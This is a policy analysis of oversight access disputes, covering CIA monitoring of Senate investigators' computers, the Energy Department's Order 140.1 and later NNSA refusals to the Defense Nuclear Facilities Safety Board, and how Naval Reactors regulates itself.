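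According to the board, the CIA argued in its defense that the network held the identities of officers and informants, which the agency had a legal duty to protect. Its monitoring had caught Senate staff breaking the rules before, and the committee had removed one of them from the team after a 2009 incident. The lawyers also wanted to be certain before accusing the Senate of anything. A CIA spokesman told PBS that the officers had acted without malice and were trying to find out whether there had been a security breach.

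The security concern was real, but it does not justify everything the CIA did. The first search established that the documents were on the Senate's side, and the CIA could have told Feinstein so immediately. The second was meant to find out what her staff had read and printed, which is quite different from looking for a missing cable at their request. The board was right that a signed agreement would have prevented much of the argument. But it gave too much weight to a standard login warning, which Senate employees had to click through to reach the evidence, and too little to a letter in which the committee's leaders had set out their terms. Neither inquiry examined the conduct of the Senate staff, which never got a similar official review.

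Ownership of the computers may also have affected the legal outcome. A Senate aide told PBS that no criminal charges were brought partly because the Senate's drives were on a CIA network subject to monitoring. In a July 2014 letter quoted in emptywheel's *Under Clapper's Continuous Monitoring CIA Could Continuously Monitor SSCI on CIA Network*, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that Congress's own classified networks are generally not subject to that kind of user monitoring. If the CIA had sent copies to the Senate, CIA security staff would have had no drafts or emails to search.

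The accountability board recommended that any future shared network have a signed agreement covering ownership, monitoring and security incidents. It also advised the CIA not to make the same officer responsible for running a system and overseeing it. Those changes would help, but the overseer's working papers would still be on the agency's computers.

The executive branch also controlled how much of the finished study the public could read. It declassified a redacted summary of about 500 pages, which the committee released in December 2014, and kept the full 6,700-page version classified. The Independent reported that the CIA inspector general's office later lost its copy of the full study.

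### Clearances since 2025

In June 2025, after an early assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites leaked, the Trump administration said it would share less classified information with Congress. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence. They reportedly included a national security aide to Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat and longtime critic of President Donald Trump. Schiff could still see classified information himself, but the aide could no longer help him with it.

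In March 2025 Trump had also ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. In December a federal judge in Washington blocked the government from enforcing that order against him, but left agencies free to revoke his clearance through their normal process. The government had relied on *Egan*, but the judge distinguished an individual judgment about security from retaliation against a lawyer for whom he represents. If higher courts accept that distinction, an overseer's staff might be able to challenge an openly retaliatory revocation, but they would still find it very hard to challenge an agency that never cleared them.

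## What did the Energy Department's Order 140.1 take from the nuclear safety board in 2018?

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because the Department of Energy both ran the country's nuclear weapons plants and regulated their safety, largely in secret. Unlike commercial nuclear power plants, the plants that made plutonium and assembled warheads had no outside safety regulator. Board member Joyce Connery recalled in 2018 that Congress had worried about the department relying on its own experts and growing complacent. That May, the department issued Order 140.1, whose text let it decide which facilities and documents the Board needed to see. Over the next few months, the Board lost much less access than the order allowed, although its staff recorded four requests that the department had not met.

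### What the Board can do

*Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2001), the Department of Energy manual that governed relations between the two agencies for 17 years, lists the Board's functions. The Board reviews the department's safety standards, investigates accidents and unsafe practices, analyzes operating data and examines designs for new plants. Its authority over a plant lasts from design until the department has shut it down and cleaned it out. The Board also keeps resident inspectors at weapons sites, who can enter nuclear facilities without an escort and use the sites' computer networks.

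The Board cannot close a plant or fine anyone. Its strongest tool is a formal public recommendation, which the Secretary of Energy must answer but may reject in whole or in part. If the Secretary accepts it, the department writes its own plan for carrying it out and promises the Board that it will do so. Jessie Roberson, another Board member, said the Board sometimes pressed the department for years through letters and hearings before it resorted to a recommendation.

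The Board had so little power over decisions that it depended heavily on access, and its right to access was unusually strong. Under 42 U.S.C. 2286c, the Secretary must "fully cooperate" and give the Board ready access to whatever facilities, people and information it "considers necessary" for its work. Congress therefore let the Board judge what it needed. The Secretary could still refuse access to a person who had no security clearance or whose duties did not require the information. That would keep an accountant on the Board's staff from reading a warhead design, but it did not let the Secretary withhold any type of document from the Board as a whole.

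### How the department rewrote the rules

The Energy Department's *Request to Conduct Evaluation of DOE Manual 140.1-1B* (Kolb, 2017) asked two officials to review the manual and propose turning it into an order. A month later the department briefed the Board. Board member Daniel Santos came away believing that the changes would clarify responsibilities inside the department and would not change its relationship with the Board.

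The department approved the Order on May 14, 2018. According to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Everything That's Happened with DOE Order 140.1 So Far* (2018), it did so without input from the Board, other interested groups or the public. Bruce Hamilton, the Board's acting chairman, knew of only one exchange beforehand. A week before the approval, he had emailed the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons program, to warn that some provisions were inappropriate.

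Matt Moury, the department's senior official for safety policy, later testified that he wasn't aware of any contractors on the drafting team. He called the Order an internal document and said that writing it was an inherently governmental job. But the department's slides introducing the Order list team members from three contractor-run national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Savannah River. So at least some of the organizations that the Board oversees appear to have helped write the rules for dealing with the Board, which had no one on the team.

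The two documents compare as follows.

| Subject | 2001 manual and earlier practice | Order 140.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | All defense nuclear facilities | Exempts lower-hazard facilities, and any facility or activity that could not harm "public health and safety" |
| People | The safety of the public and of workers is a shared goal | "Public" means people beyond the site boundary |
| Access | Ready access, with a reference to the statute | Ready access "as necessary", without the words "as the Board considers" |
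| Requests to contractors | Contractors answered and kept the department's field office informed | Contractors refer every request to a department liaison and answer only when told to |
| Drafts and internal discussions | The agencies settled disputes case by case | The department may refuse access |

The lower-hazard exemption covered facilities in Hazard Category 3 or below. The department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could spread, and it defines Category 3 facilities as those where an accident could have only local effects. The Board could ask for the information behind a classification and dispute it. But Hamilton pointed out that hazard categories appear nowhere in the law. The Order also exempted Naval Reactors, which the law does put outside the Board's authority, and Hamilton found it confusing that the department had included its own limit in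 the same list.

Moury defended the Order's new definition of the public by citing a 1993 radiation rule, which defines a member of the public as someone who is not a general employee. That rule supports treating employees separately from the public, but not excluding everyone inside the fence. A visitor touring a weapons plant would be a member of the public under the 1993 rule but not under the Order.

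The Order's omission of the words "as the Board considers" is weaker evidence than Hamilton suggested. In the manual's policy statement, the department had also promised information "necessary for the Board to accomplish its responsibilities", without specifying who would judge what was necessary. The omission mattered more in the Order because the Order also gave the department grounds for refusing. Moury told the Board that the statute allowed the Secretary to deny some information, and he cited the exception for people whose duties do not require access. The Board had the better reading of the law, because that exception depends on who is asking, and the department was using it to defend a refusal based on the kind of document the Board wanted.

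### How the Board's staff reached 29 percent

The staff estimated that the Order could limit the Board's oversight to 29 percent of the department's defense nuclear facilities. They started with a list of facilities that might fall under the Board's authority and removed those in Category 3 or below. They then removed the higher-hazard facilities without "safety-class" controls, the equipment and other safeguards that the department relies on to protect people beyond the site. The second step follows from the new definition of the public, because the department does not expect an accident at a facility without these controls to do serious harm beyond the site.

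The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Impacts of Department of Energy Order 140.1*, a set of slides that all four members approved in October 2018, shows large reductions in the Board's oversight at most sites. The Board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the department buries waste from weapons work. That plant is in Category 2 but has no safety-class controls.

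The 71 percent estimate is a worst case based on the literal wording of the Order. It counts a small storage building the same as a plutonium plant, so it does not measure the share of the danger that would have gone unwatched. The department also denied that it meant to apply the Order this way. Moury said the department did not intend the Order to restrict the Board to facilities with safety-class controls, and an NNSA official promised to support reviews at every Category 2 facility.

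### The department's defense

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board held its first hearing on the Order on August 28, 2018. Hamilton had cast the only vote against holding it, but he opened by saying he had been wrong. The transcript is titled *First Public Hearing on the Department of Energy's Interface* (2018).

Dan Brouillette, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, testified that the department had "blurred the distinction" between its own responsibility as owner of the plants and the role of outside advisers. He said that when it came to safe operations, "the buck stops squarely at our door". He also said the department would keep giving the Board the information the Board's mission required, but reserved the right to control information until the department had made a decision. Brouillette left before the members began their questions.

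The two officials who stayed had both worked on the Board's staff, Moury for about 18 years and Ike White, the NNSA's chief of staff, for 13. White had spent four of those years as a resident inspector at Pantex, the Texas plant where the NNSA assembles and dismantles warheads. Moury argued that the old manual was out of date and did not cover a newer legal procedure for draft recommendations. Santos agreed with much of this, but he objected that the department had also changed the scope of independent oversight. Connery wanted to know what problem those changes solved.

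White answered that little would change. He had told the managers of the NNSA's plants and laboratories that the exemption was not a reason to keep the Board out of Category 3 facilities or to deny it information about them. He asked the Board to tell him if anyone did. Connery replied that his training seemed to contradict the Order's text. She worried about what would happen "when you go away and your successor comes along" and applies it as written.

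Moury said the Order put no requirements on the Board, which could ignore the hazard categories if it liked. But he agreed with Connery's description that, although the Board could go wherever it wanted, the department would resist requests it considered excessive and would not necessarily answer a recommendation it thought had no bearing on public safety. Under that approach, the Board could keep every right of entry and still have much less effect, because it can only advise the department on what it finds.

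### Advice about workers

The effect was clearest in recommendations about workers. In 2012 the Board had warned about Building 235-F at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where more than a thousand people routinely worked nearby. In one fire scenario, if no safeguards worked, a nearby worker could receive a calculated radiation dose of 27,000 rem. The department generally requires safety controls where workers could receive more than 100 rem. It accepted the Board's recommendation, removed combustible material and electrical equipment, and installed a fire alarm and detection system.

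Hamilton asked what would happen if the Board made the same recommendation under the new Order. Moury thought the department would probably have taken the same steps, but if only workers were at risk, it would not have written a formal plan with commitments to the Board. Without those commitments, the Board would have nothing to hold the department to when money ran short, though this might not matter for a building the department already wanted to fix.

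The department had already applied this reasoning to a draft recommendation about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at Savannah River. It declined to respond to the draft's substance because it considered worker safety outside the Board's authority. White argued that the draft had not connected the danger to the public. Roberson then read out a passage that did, which mentioned both nearby workers and the people responsible for protecting the public.

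The department's position was also new. At least 13 of the Board's earlier recommendations had explicitly discussed worker safety, and according to Chris Roscetti, the Board's technical director, the department had not questioned the Board's authority in any of its responses.

The Board argued on technical grounds that safety at a nuclear plant depends on several layers of protection, some of which are workers. White acknowledged that the NNSA relied on workers to help protect the public. A fault that injures one employee may also be an early sign of a failure that could later release radiation beyond the site. An overseer allowed to examine only the last layer would have to wait until the others had failed.

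### Drafts and closed meetings

The department had a stronger case for keeping some discussions private. White said staff were sometimes reluctant to raise problems in front of outside observers. He also argued that if the Board stepped in before the department had finished reviewing a contractor's work, nobody would learn whether the department could have found the faults itself. The two agencies had argued about such meetings for years, and White had dealt with these disputes as a resident inspector.

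But neither he nor Moury gave a precise definition of a "deliberative" document or meeting when Connery asked for one. Roscetti gave three examples of what a broad definition might cover: early information during an emergency, safety analyses that a contractor had submitted but the department had not yet approved, and the meetings at which contractors work out what went wrong after an abnormal event. He understood that some sites had already begun to treat submitted safety analyses as off limits. White disagreed with those sites and said a contractor's finished submission was ready for the Board to see, though he wanted the department's reviewers to have time with it first.

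Early access matters because changing a design is much cheaper than rebuilding a plant. Connery said this was why Congress had asked the Board for its views on new construction "early and often." If the department shared documents only after making its decision, the Board's advice would come when it was most expensive to follow.

### The requests that failed

By August the Board's staff were waiting longer for several documents while contractors worked out what the new wording required of them. In most cases department officials eventually overruled contractors who had refused. Roscetti listed four requests that the department had still not met:

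- documents needed to check a worker's safety complaint at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico
- documents on the safety problems of moving the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility to shift work
- access to the deliberations in safety studies of work on nuclear explosives at Pantex
- the technical basis for Los Alamos's new definition of a violent reaction in high explosives.

Roscetti understood that the department had withheld the last two as deliberative. He did not know the reasons for the first two, so the record does not establish that the Order caused all four refusals.

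In November an assistant secretary of the department testified that it had satisfied about 2,000 requests from the Board in the 2018 fiscal year, a thousand of them since it issued the Order. Four refusals would be well under one percent of either figure, and some of the four may have been resolved by then. But this comparison gives every request equal weight. A refusal to hand over records about a worker's complaint could hide a serious danger, even if the department supplied hundreds of routine documents.

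### The letter and the second hearing

The hearing strengthened the Board's opposition to the Order. On September 17, Hamilton (2018) wrote to Energy Secretary Rick Perry that the Order "wrongly attempts to diminish the Board's ability to perform its statutory mandate". In an enclosure, the Board objected to the exemptions, the definition of the public, the department's claim to decide what access the Board needed, and the limits on deliberative information. It offered to help revise the Order if Perry suspended it. The Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018) reported that the Board's Republican and Democratic members held this position unanimously and had also written to the congressional committees responsible for defense and spending.

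Perry had not formally replied by November 28, when the Board held its second hearing, on the department's cleanup program. Assistant Secretary Anne White, who headed the program, testified that she had telephoned the sites and that relations with the Board were good. She said she could not imagine denying the Board's inspectors access to a Category 3 facility. Jay Mullis, the cleanup manager at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, said he had seen no change either. He acknowledged that he had occasionally asked inspectors to stay out of a meeting and briefed them afterwards, but this practice began before the Order.

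The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Second Public Hearing on the Department of Energy's Interface* (2018) partly supports them. Roscetti knew of no case in which a resident inspector had trouble entering a cleanup site. Santos mentioned a delay in getting information linked to a Los Alamos database on criticality, the danger of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, but said the department was still eventually providing what the Board asked for.

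However, it was too early to conclude the Order was harmless. The department was still writing it into contracts, which Mullis expected to take up to another six months at Oak Ridge. His contractors had told him the Order would have no impact, but Santos pointed out that contractors usually mean cost when they talk about impact, and that they tend to follow the letter of a contract.

It was also unclear who would settle a disagreement. The Order let the Secretary or a designee refuse a request. Anne White didn't know of anyone Perry had given that power to, and she couldn't imagine the two sides reaching a deadlock. But Roscetti called the department's site liaisons the "final deciders" on whether his staff got what they requested. A liaison could therefore withhold a document without the Secretary having to refuse the request.

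The Board planned its third hearing for February 2019 in New Mexico, where Los Alamos and the waste plant are located. The Order was still in force when the dispute moved to Congress that year.

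## Did a stronger statute secure the nuclear safety board's access?

Congress responded to the 2018 order by rewriting the Board's access rights in December 2019, and the two agencies agreed on further details in 2022. In January 2026 the Board told Congress that the department had not formally refused it any information in the previous six months. By July, with the stronger law still in force, the Board was reporting eight refusals and describing its access problems as the most significant in its history.

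### What Congress changed

The new wording came in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. The old law gave the Board "ready access". The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* now requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary" for its work. Congress also dealt with the order's main restrictions:

- The department must give access "without regard to the hazard or risk category assigned to a facility", so it can no longer exempt lower-hazard plants.
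- The Secretary's two existing grounds for denying a person information, clearance and duties, are now the "only" ones.
- The Board may not publish legally protected information it receives, "including deliberative process information". This ban would make little sense if the department could withhold all such information from the Board.
- The Board's mission expressly includes the health and safety of employees and contractors, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

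If the Secretary denies a written request, he must tell the Board in writing. Every six months the Board must give the congressional defense committees a list of the requests he has denied, and the Secretary must send them his own list with reasons.

The law still has gaps. Contractors run the plants, but they have to cooperate only as far as their contracts provide or they consent. The access provision sets no penalty for refusing and names nobody to settle disputes. The Board can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them, but only the chairperson or a member the chairperson designates may sign them.

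The department replaced the 2018 order with Order 140.1A. In an April 2026 letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) wrote that the new order acknowledged the Board's right to deliberative information. The department and the Board still disagreed about how to interpret it. In February 2022, at Congress's direction, they signed a memorandum of understanding on access and communication and added a supplementary agreement that June. According to the Board, these documents covered its staff's longstanding access to safety meetings, schedules and site databases.

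### How the Board lost its quorum

The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Until it was amended in 2019, the Board's founding law let a member whose term had ended stay until a successor took office (DNFSB, 2016). The amended law requires the member to leave unless the Board would then lack a quorum (DNFSB, 2023).

Board officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the change was meant to ensure turnover among members who did not work well together. Outside reviews in 2018 had blamed many of the Board's problems on a dysfunctional relationship among its members. But GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes how hard it is to replace a member. Both members then serving had waited more than a year for nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the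 seat is empty, and the newest member had lost nearly two years that way.

The chair left at the end of her term in January 2025, leaving the Board with two members. Thomas Summers, whom an undated DNFSB web page lists as acting chair, had to leave when his term ended in October because the Board no longer had a quorum to preserve. That left only Patricia Lee. The old rule would have let Summers stay, but the Board would still have lacked a quorum with two members. The larger problem was that the President and the Senate had not filled the empty seats. The Board had not had all five members since 2017.

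GAO reported that after a year without a quorum, the agency can essentially offer only nonbinding advice. Board officials said it could not hold hearings or make formal recommendations. Its staff of about 110 could keep working, including the resident inspectors at five of the department's ten active nuclear weapons and cleanup sites. The officials worried that the department would take the staff's findings less seriously without the backing of a full Board. Department officials told GAO that the Board's status did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it.

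### From delays to refusals

The year without a quorum ended in January 2026. That month Lee (2026) reported to Congress that the Secretary had not formally denied any request in the second half of 2025, but that the department had left several unanswered. It had missed deadlines for new safety standards it had promised the Board, and it had not scheduled a briefing on how staff changes would affect its own safety oversight.

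The most serious delay concerned PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada. Scientists there combine nuclear material with high explosives in experiments designed to avoid a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board warned that an uncontrolled detonation could release enough radioactive material to threaten workers and nearby communities, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026).

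The NNSA, the department's weapons agency, was considering exempting the laboratory from some fire safety requirements, including those for automatic fire suppression. Its own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the matter with the NNSA. While they waited, NNSA leaders conditionally approved the exemption. The Board therefore could not comment before the decision, even though the NNSA had never refused its request.

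In the July report, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials from the first half of 2026. All eight came from the NNSA.

| What the Board's staff wanted | When the NNSA refused or cut access | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety call between the NNSA and its sites | January 28 | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Safety, operations and startup reports from the Nevada office | January 29; later sent with redactions | The redacted parts did not concern defense nuclear facilities |
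| Schedules for safety analyses in Nevada | By March 19; later sent with redactions | Same reason |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee | March 26 and April 13 | The reports contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| To observe a planning meeting on building and equipment upgrades in Nevada | May 19 and June 2 | The meetings were pre-decisional and largely about other kinds of facility |
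| Technical reviews supporting two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex in Texas | June 2 | The documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| To observe meetings that plan the Nevada experiments | June 2 | An "internal review" had decided against it |
| The schedule of those experiments | June 2 | It went beyond the Board's "mission and operational focus" |

None of these refusals kept an inspector out of a building, and the NNSA did share some material, such as the slides from its safety call. But the law allows refusals only on the basis of an individual's clearance or duties, and the NNSA based none of these refusals on either. The last reason in the table comes closest, but it concerns what the whole Board needs to know rather than an individual.

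The Board listed nine more requests that the department had neither met nor explicitly refused, and called them constructive denials. Later events had made two of them moot. Others concerned a finished study of how to produce plutonium cores for warheads, and draft changes to the rules that protect workers from radiation. In February the NNSA had also cut off the staff's access to databases in Nevada without telling them.

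One of the nine stopped a safety review. The Board's staff were examining the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where stray electrical energy could cause a serious accident. They had requested 33 documents. The NNSA took part in two meetings, then paused its cooperation on March 11 while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not answered by the July report.

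The two reports are not quite comparable, because in January Lee treated the department's silence on PULSE as a delay, but by July the Board was counting long silences as denials. Even so, the eight explicit refusals were new, and several ended access that the Board's staff had held for years.

### The department's case

Senior officials James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office set out the department's position in a March 10 memorandum to site managers. The Board attached the memorandum to its April letter. They wrote that the department must cooperate fully with the Board's legally authorized work, but that field offices had complained of Board staff seeking access beyond that. They described the Board as an advisory body and stressed that the department had to protect its independence and executive privilege.

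The memorandum told staff not to give the Board draft standards or "executive deliberative information", on the ground that the Board could review only standards in force. It also generally excluded nuclear weapons, and facilities that were not both defense-related and nuclear, from the Board's oversight. Employees who doubted that a request was within the Board's authority were to withhold the information and send the request to headquarters and the department's lawyers. Where existing orders conflicted with the memorandum, staff were to follow the memorandum until the department rewrote the orders. Two officials thus set aside the parts of Order 140.1A that recognized the Board's rights, without first issuing a new order.

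The Board replied that Congress had given the Board, not the Secretary, the job of deciding what access the Board needed. It pointed out that the memorandum cited the law's exclusion of "the safety of atomic weapons" but left out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any weapons information necessary for its work. For instance, the Board checks the safety of the plant where workers take a warhead apart, but it does not review the warhead's design.

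The department is right that the Board's authority has limits. The Nevada site has facilities the Board does not oversee, and some of the redacted passages may have concerned only those. But the Board's staff could not check that without reading the passages, and a fault in a shared system could matter to a nuclear facility even if the report described it under another heading. The memorandum's argument about deliberative information is weaker. Congress could have stated the Board's right to such material more directly, but it is hard to see why it would forbid the Board to publish documents the Board could not get.

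The memorandum also cannot have caused every refusal, because the NNSA had closed its safety call to the Board and stopped sending the Nevada reports six weeks earlier, in January.

### Does the missing quorum excuse the department?

Some career officials told the Board that the department had not answered certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum, an explanation that does not appear in the memorandum. The Board replied in April that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that it had lawfully delegated some of its functions to its staff, along with some of the chairperson's powers.

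The Board has the better argument on access, since the provision contains no exception for a Board with empty seats. The officials may have a stronger case on reporting requirements, which the law makes binding on the Secretary when "the Board" establishes them. Lee imposed some of these alone, and a court might ask whether one member could do so. But the department also missed the January 2026 deadline for an annual report on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions, which the Board had required in 2022, when it had three members.

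Losing its quorum probably weakened the Board in a more practical way. It could no longer question department officials at a public hearing, as it had in 2018. The law's rule on signatures also makes it doubtful that Lee could issue a subpoena, unless the delegated powers include issuing subpoenas.

### Nevada and Savannah River

The restrictions in Nevada were still causing concern in November 2026, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described limits on the Board's access to unredacted reports, schedules of hazardous work and databases. The same restrictions appear in the July report. They probably do more harm in Nevada than they would elsewhere, because the Board has no resident inspector there, so its staff depend on documents and remote meetings to learn what is going on.

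At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, by contrast, the Board's resident inspectors could still see a good deal for themselves. DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) describes them touring part of the site in May, when other Board staff also visited to observe training and maintenance. The Board later published a one-page report on a fire that broke out at the site's national laboratory on October 28. Workers were trying to recover a rare type of plutonium inside a sealed safety box when residue from filters caught fire. According to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*, the Board's report said they were using "orders of magnitude greater quantities" than before.

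The extinguishing system released its chemicals into the room but failed to put out the fire. One worker suffered skin and eye irritation and brief shortness of breath. The fire burned for 45 minutes, and some emergency responders could not get through security because their badges lacked the right designation. Workers found no radioactive contamination. The NNSA said that the public had never been at risk and that it was reviewing its emergency plans.

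The Board's staff also reported two near misses in August at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). These reports show that the department had not shut the Board out of its plants. But they cover past events, while many of the 2026 refusals concerned plans, draft rules and exemptions, which the Board could have commented on before anyone was at risk.

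### What the reporting duty achieved

The duty to report to Congress remained effective after the Board lost its quorum. In 2018 the public learned of four unmet requests largely because the Board held a hearing. In 2026 a single member could not hold a hearing but could still give Congress a list of seventeen refused or overdue requests, with dates and the NNSA's stated reasons. The list also helped people outside Congress follow the dispute. In October the Arms Control Association held a briefing titled *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*.

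As far as the public record shows, the report did not reverse any of the eight denials. The NNSA had already begun sending two sets of Nevada documents again in March, with redactions, after the Board's staff asked a second time. In April the Board warned Energy Secretary Chris Wright that it would report the unresolved requests to Congress, and asked for an answer within 30 days. He had not replied by July 10. The prospect of a critical report was evidently not enough to make the department respond.

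The wording of the law may have made it easier for the Secretary not to answer. He must give written notice, and send Congress his reasons, when "the Secretary denies access". In April the Board asked Wright either to meet its requests or to deny them formally, and he did neither. NNSA officials had issued all the refusals, so the department could argue that the Secretary himself had not denied access and had nothing to explain. Congress could close this gap by treating a refusal by any department official, or a failure to answer within a fixed number of days, as a denial by the Secretary.

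## How does Naval Reactors regulate itself?

The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both building and regulating the US Navy's reactors, and relies on frequent reports from the office's own inspectors, engineers and contractors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no jurisdiction over the office, and other outsiders check its work only occasionally. By its own account, the office had never had a reactor accident as of 2003. But its inspections have missed falsified records and cheating on exams, in one case for at least seven years.

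### One director in two departments

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the program in 1948 and ran it for 34 years, holding one post in the Navy and another in the civilian agency then in charge of atomic energy. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan made the dual role permanent in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982).

The order puts the same person in charge of naval nuclear propulsion in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in the field. The secretaries of the two departments appoint the director to an eight-year term, with the President's approval.

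The director's job covers a reactor's whole life, from research and design through purchasing, construction and maintenance to disposal. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* calls this "cradle-to-grave responsibility". The director also writes and enforces the safety rules that protect crews, workers and the public, and manages the program's money. In civilian nuclear power, by contrast, a company runs the plant and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates it.

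The order protects the director from pressure mainly by providing a long term in office and access to senior officials. On the Navy side, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations. On the energy side, according to the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director reports to the Energy Secretary through the head of the NNSA. The director may also go directly to the Secretary of the Navy or the Energy Secretary, which would make it hard for a superior to suppress a warning.

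The two secretaries can end the eight-year term early if they agree, and the order does not require them to give reasons or tell Congress. An inspector general has more protection from removal, at least on paper.

The order is harder to change. Congress gave it the force of law in 1984 and said in 1999 that it would stay in effect "until changed by law", according to the text on GovInfo. In December 2025, Congress enacted a similar clause in the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. An energy secretary therefore cannot rewrite the director's powers alone, although the department was able to rewrite its rules for dealing with the Board in 2018.

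### How problems reach the director

The most detailed public account of Naval Reactors comes from the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange (NNBE), which NASA and the Navy began in August 2002 to compare their safety practices. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) mainly covered SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to keep submarines from flooding. The next report, by NASA (2003), examined Naval Reactors. At the time, the office had about 380 people at headquarters and 240 in field offices, and was responsible for 103 reactors.

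The director used field offices to monitor work done by other people. About 70 staff were stationed at each of the two laboratories that designed the reactors, and between six and 20 at each of six shipyards. The field staff belonged to headquarters, and the senior officials who led them often returned there to take the top jobs. At the shipyards, the staff watched work on any of the three daily shifts, usually without warning, and could stop an unsafe operation. When they recorded a less serious problem, the responsible manager had a week to explain how he would fix it.

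The director also received regular letters, many of them from people who worked for contractors or commanded ships.

| Who reported | How | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of field offices | Letters and private conversations | Every two weeks |
| Heads of the main contractors, including both laboratories | Written reports and private conversations | Every two weeks |
| Many of the contractors' next-level managers | Letters | Every four weeks |
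| Captains of nuclear-powered ships | Letters | Every three months, or monthly during maintenance |

Each writer also had to discuss the subject with the headquarters staff responsible for it, so the contractors and field offices could not use these letters to go to the director without the engineers' knowledge. The engineers, in turn, could not filter the news before it reached the director.

Separate rules required ships and other sites to report any departure from normal operation, including human error. Many reports concerned trivial faults such as blown fuses. The office sorted problems by severity, and for the most serious ones a ship's captain or the head of a facility had to write directly to the director. Headquarters engineers reviewed each report and the proposed remedy, and other sites received copies so they could avoid the same problem. The aim was to correct small faults before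 they combined into an accident.

### How engineers recorded dissent

Suppose an engineer at one of the laboratories wanted to replace a type of pump. The laboratory had to write its recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. If anyone at the laboratory disagreed, the recommendation had to include the objection and explain why the laboratory had not accepted it. An objection about reactor safety also had to go to the laboratory's general manager.

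At headquarters, the engineer responsible for pumps collected comments, wrote a reply and circulated it to the other specialists whose agreement it needed. The director received a pink copy at the same time and could put the reply on hold. Each specialist had to judge whether the change was sound in their own field and whether it made sense overall. If the engineers and their section heads could not agree, the objectors wrote a formal dissent. The director then heard both sides and either decided or asked for more analysis. Even after that, the laboratory was supposed to speak up if it saw a technical problem with the answer.

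Nobody could take an official action by email, and engineers had to document any telephone conversation they relied on. This must have been slow, but it meant that an engineer who objected left a written record, and that the director could not easily claim ignorance later.

The office's reactor safety section was only one of about 25 sections and had no special veto. Its head managed no equipment and so had less reason to trade safety for cost. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, wanted safety to be part of everyone's work rather than the job of a separate department. The engineer who proposed the new pump therefore remained responsible for its safety, whoever else had approved it.

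### How the office checked crews and shipyards

Once a year a small team called the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board tested each ship's crew, usually over two or three days. The board gave written exams to the whole engineering department, interviewed selected sailors, read the department's records and watched an emergency drill. It reported to the ship's superiors and to Naval Reactors at the same time, so neither could keep a bad result from the other. The board was not fully independent, however, because it applied standards that the director set.

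Headquarters also sent about 20 senior staff to audit each nuclear shipyard and training site every two years. Site managers first had to assess their own weaknesses, and the auditors criticized them for any problem their assessment had missed. This gave managers a good reason to admit faults that the auditors were likely to find, but less reason to look for faults that nobody else was likely to notice.

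### What investigators learned after the Columbia accident

NASA paused the exchange when it lost the space shuttle Columbia on February 1, 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that shuttle managers had decided the foam strike on the shuttle was only a maintenance problem long before anyone had analyzed it. Engineers who disagreed had difficulty getting their views to top managers. The board cited Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets as examples of how to do better.

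They particularly admired how Naval Reactors encouraged minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, its managers were supposed to look for objections themselves. The office also taught its staff about accidents at other organizations. By May 2003 it had given its three-hour seminar on the 1986 Challenger accident 143 times, while NASA had no regular training of that kind for its own managers.

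The investigators concluded that technical and safety decisions should rest with people independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and wrote that Naval Reactors separated these roles. NASA, by contrast, described Naval Reactors as having "total programmatic and safety responsibility" and thought it was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. In SUBSAFE, program managers needed the agreement of a chief engineer outside their own chain of command.

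NASA's description fits the executive order better, because the director is responsible for both the budget and safety. The investigators were right in a narrower sense, because the technical staff were independent of the people who wanted a ship at sea on time, though not of the director. A project officer at Naval Reactors could not simply overrule the technical sections, and a ship's captain had to operate the reactor within limits that the office set. NASA's team suggested that the agency consider SUBSAFE as a model of independent safety inspection.

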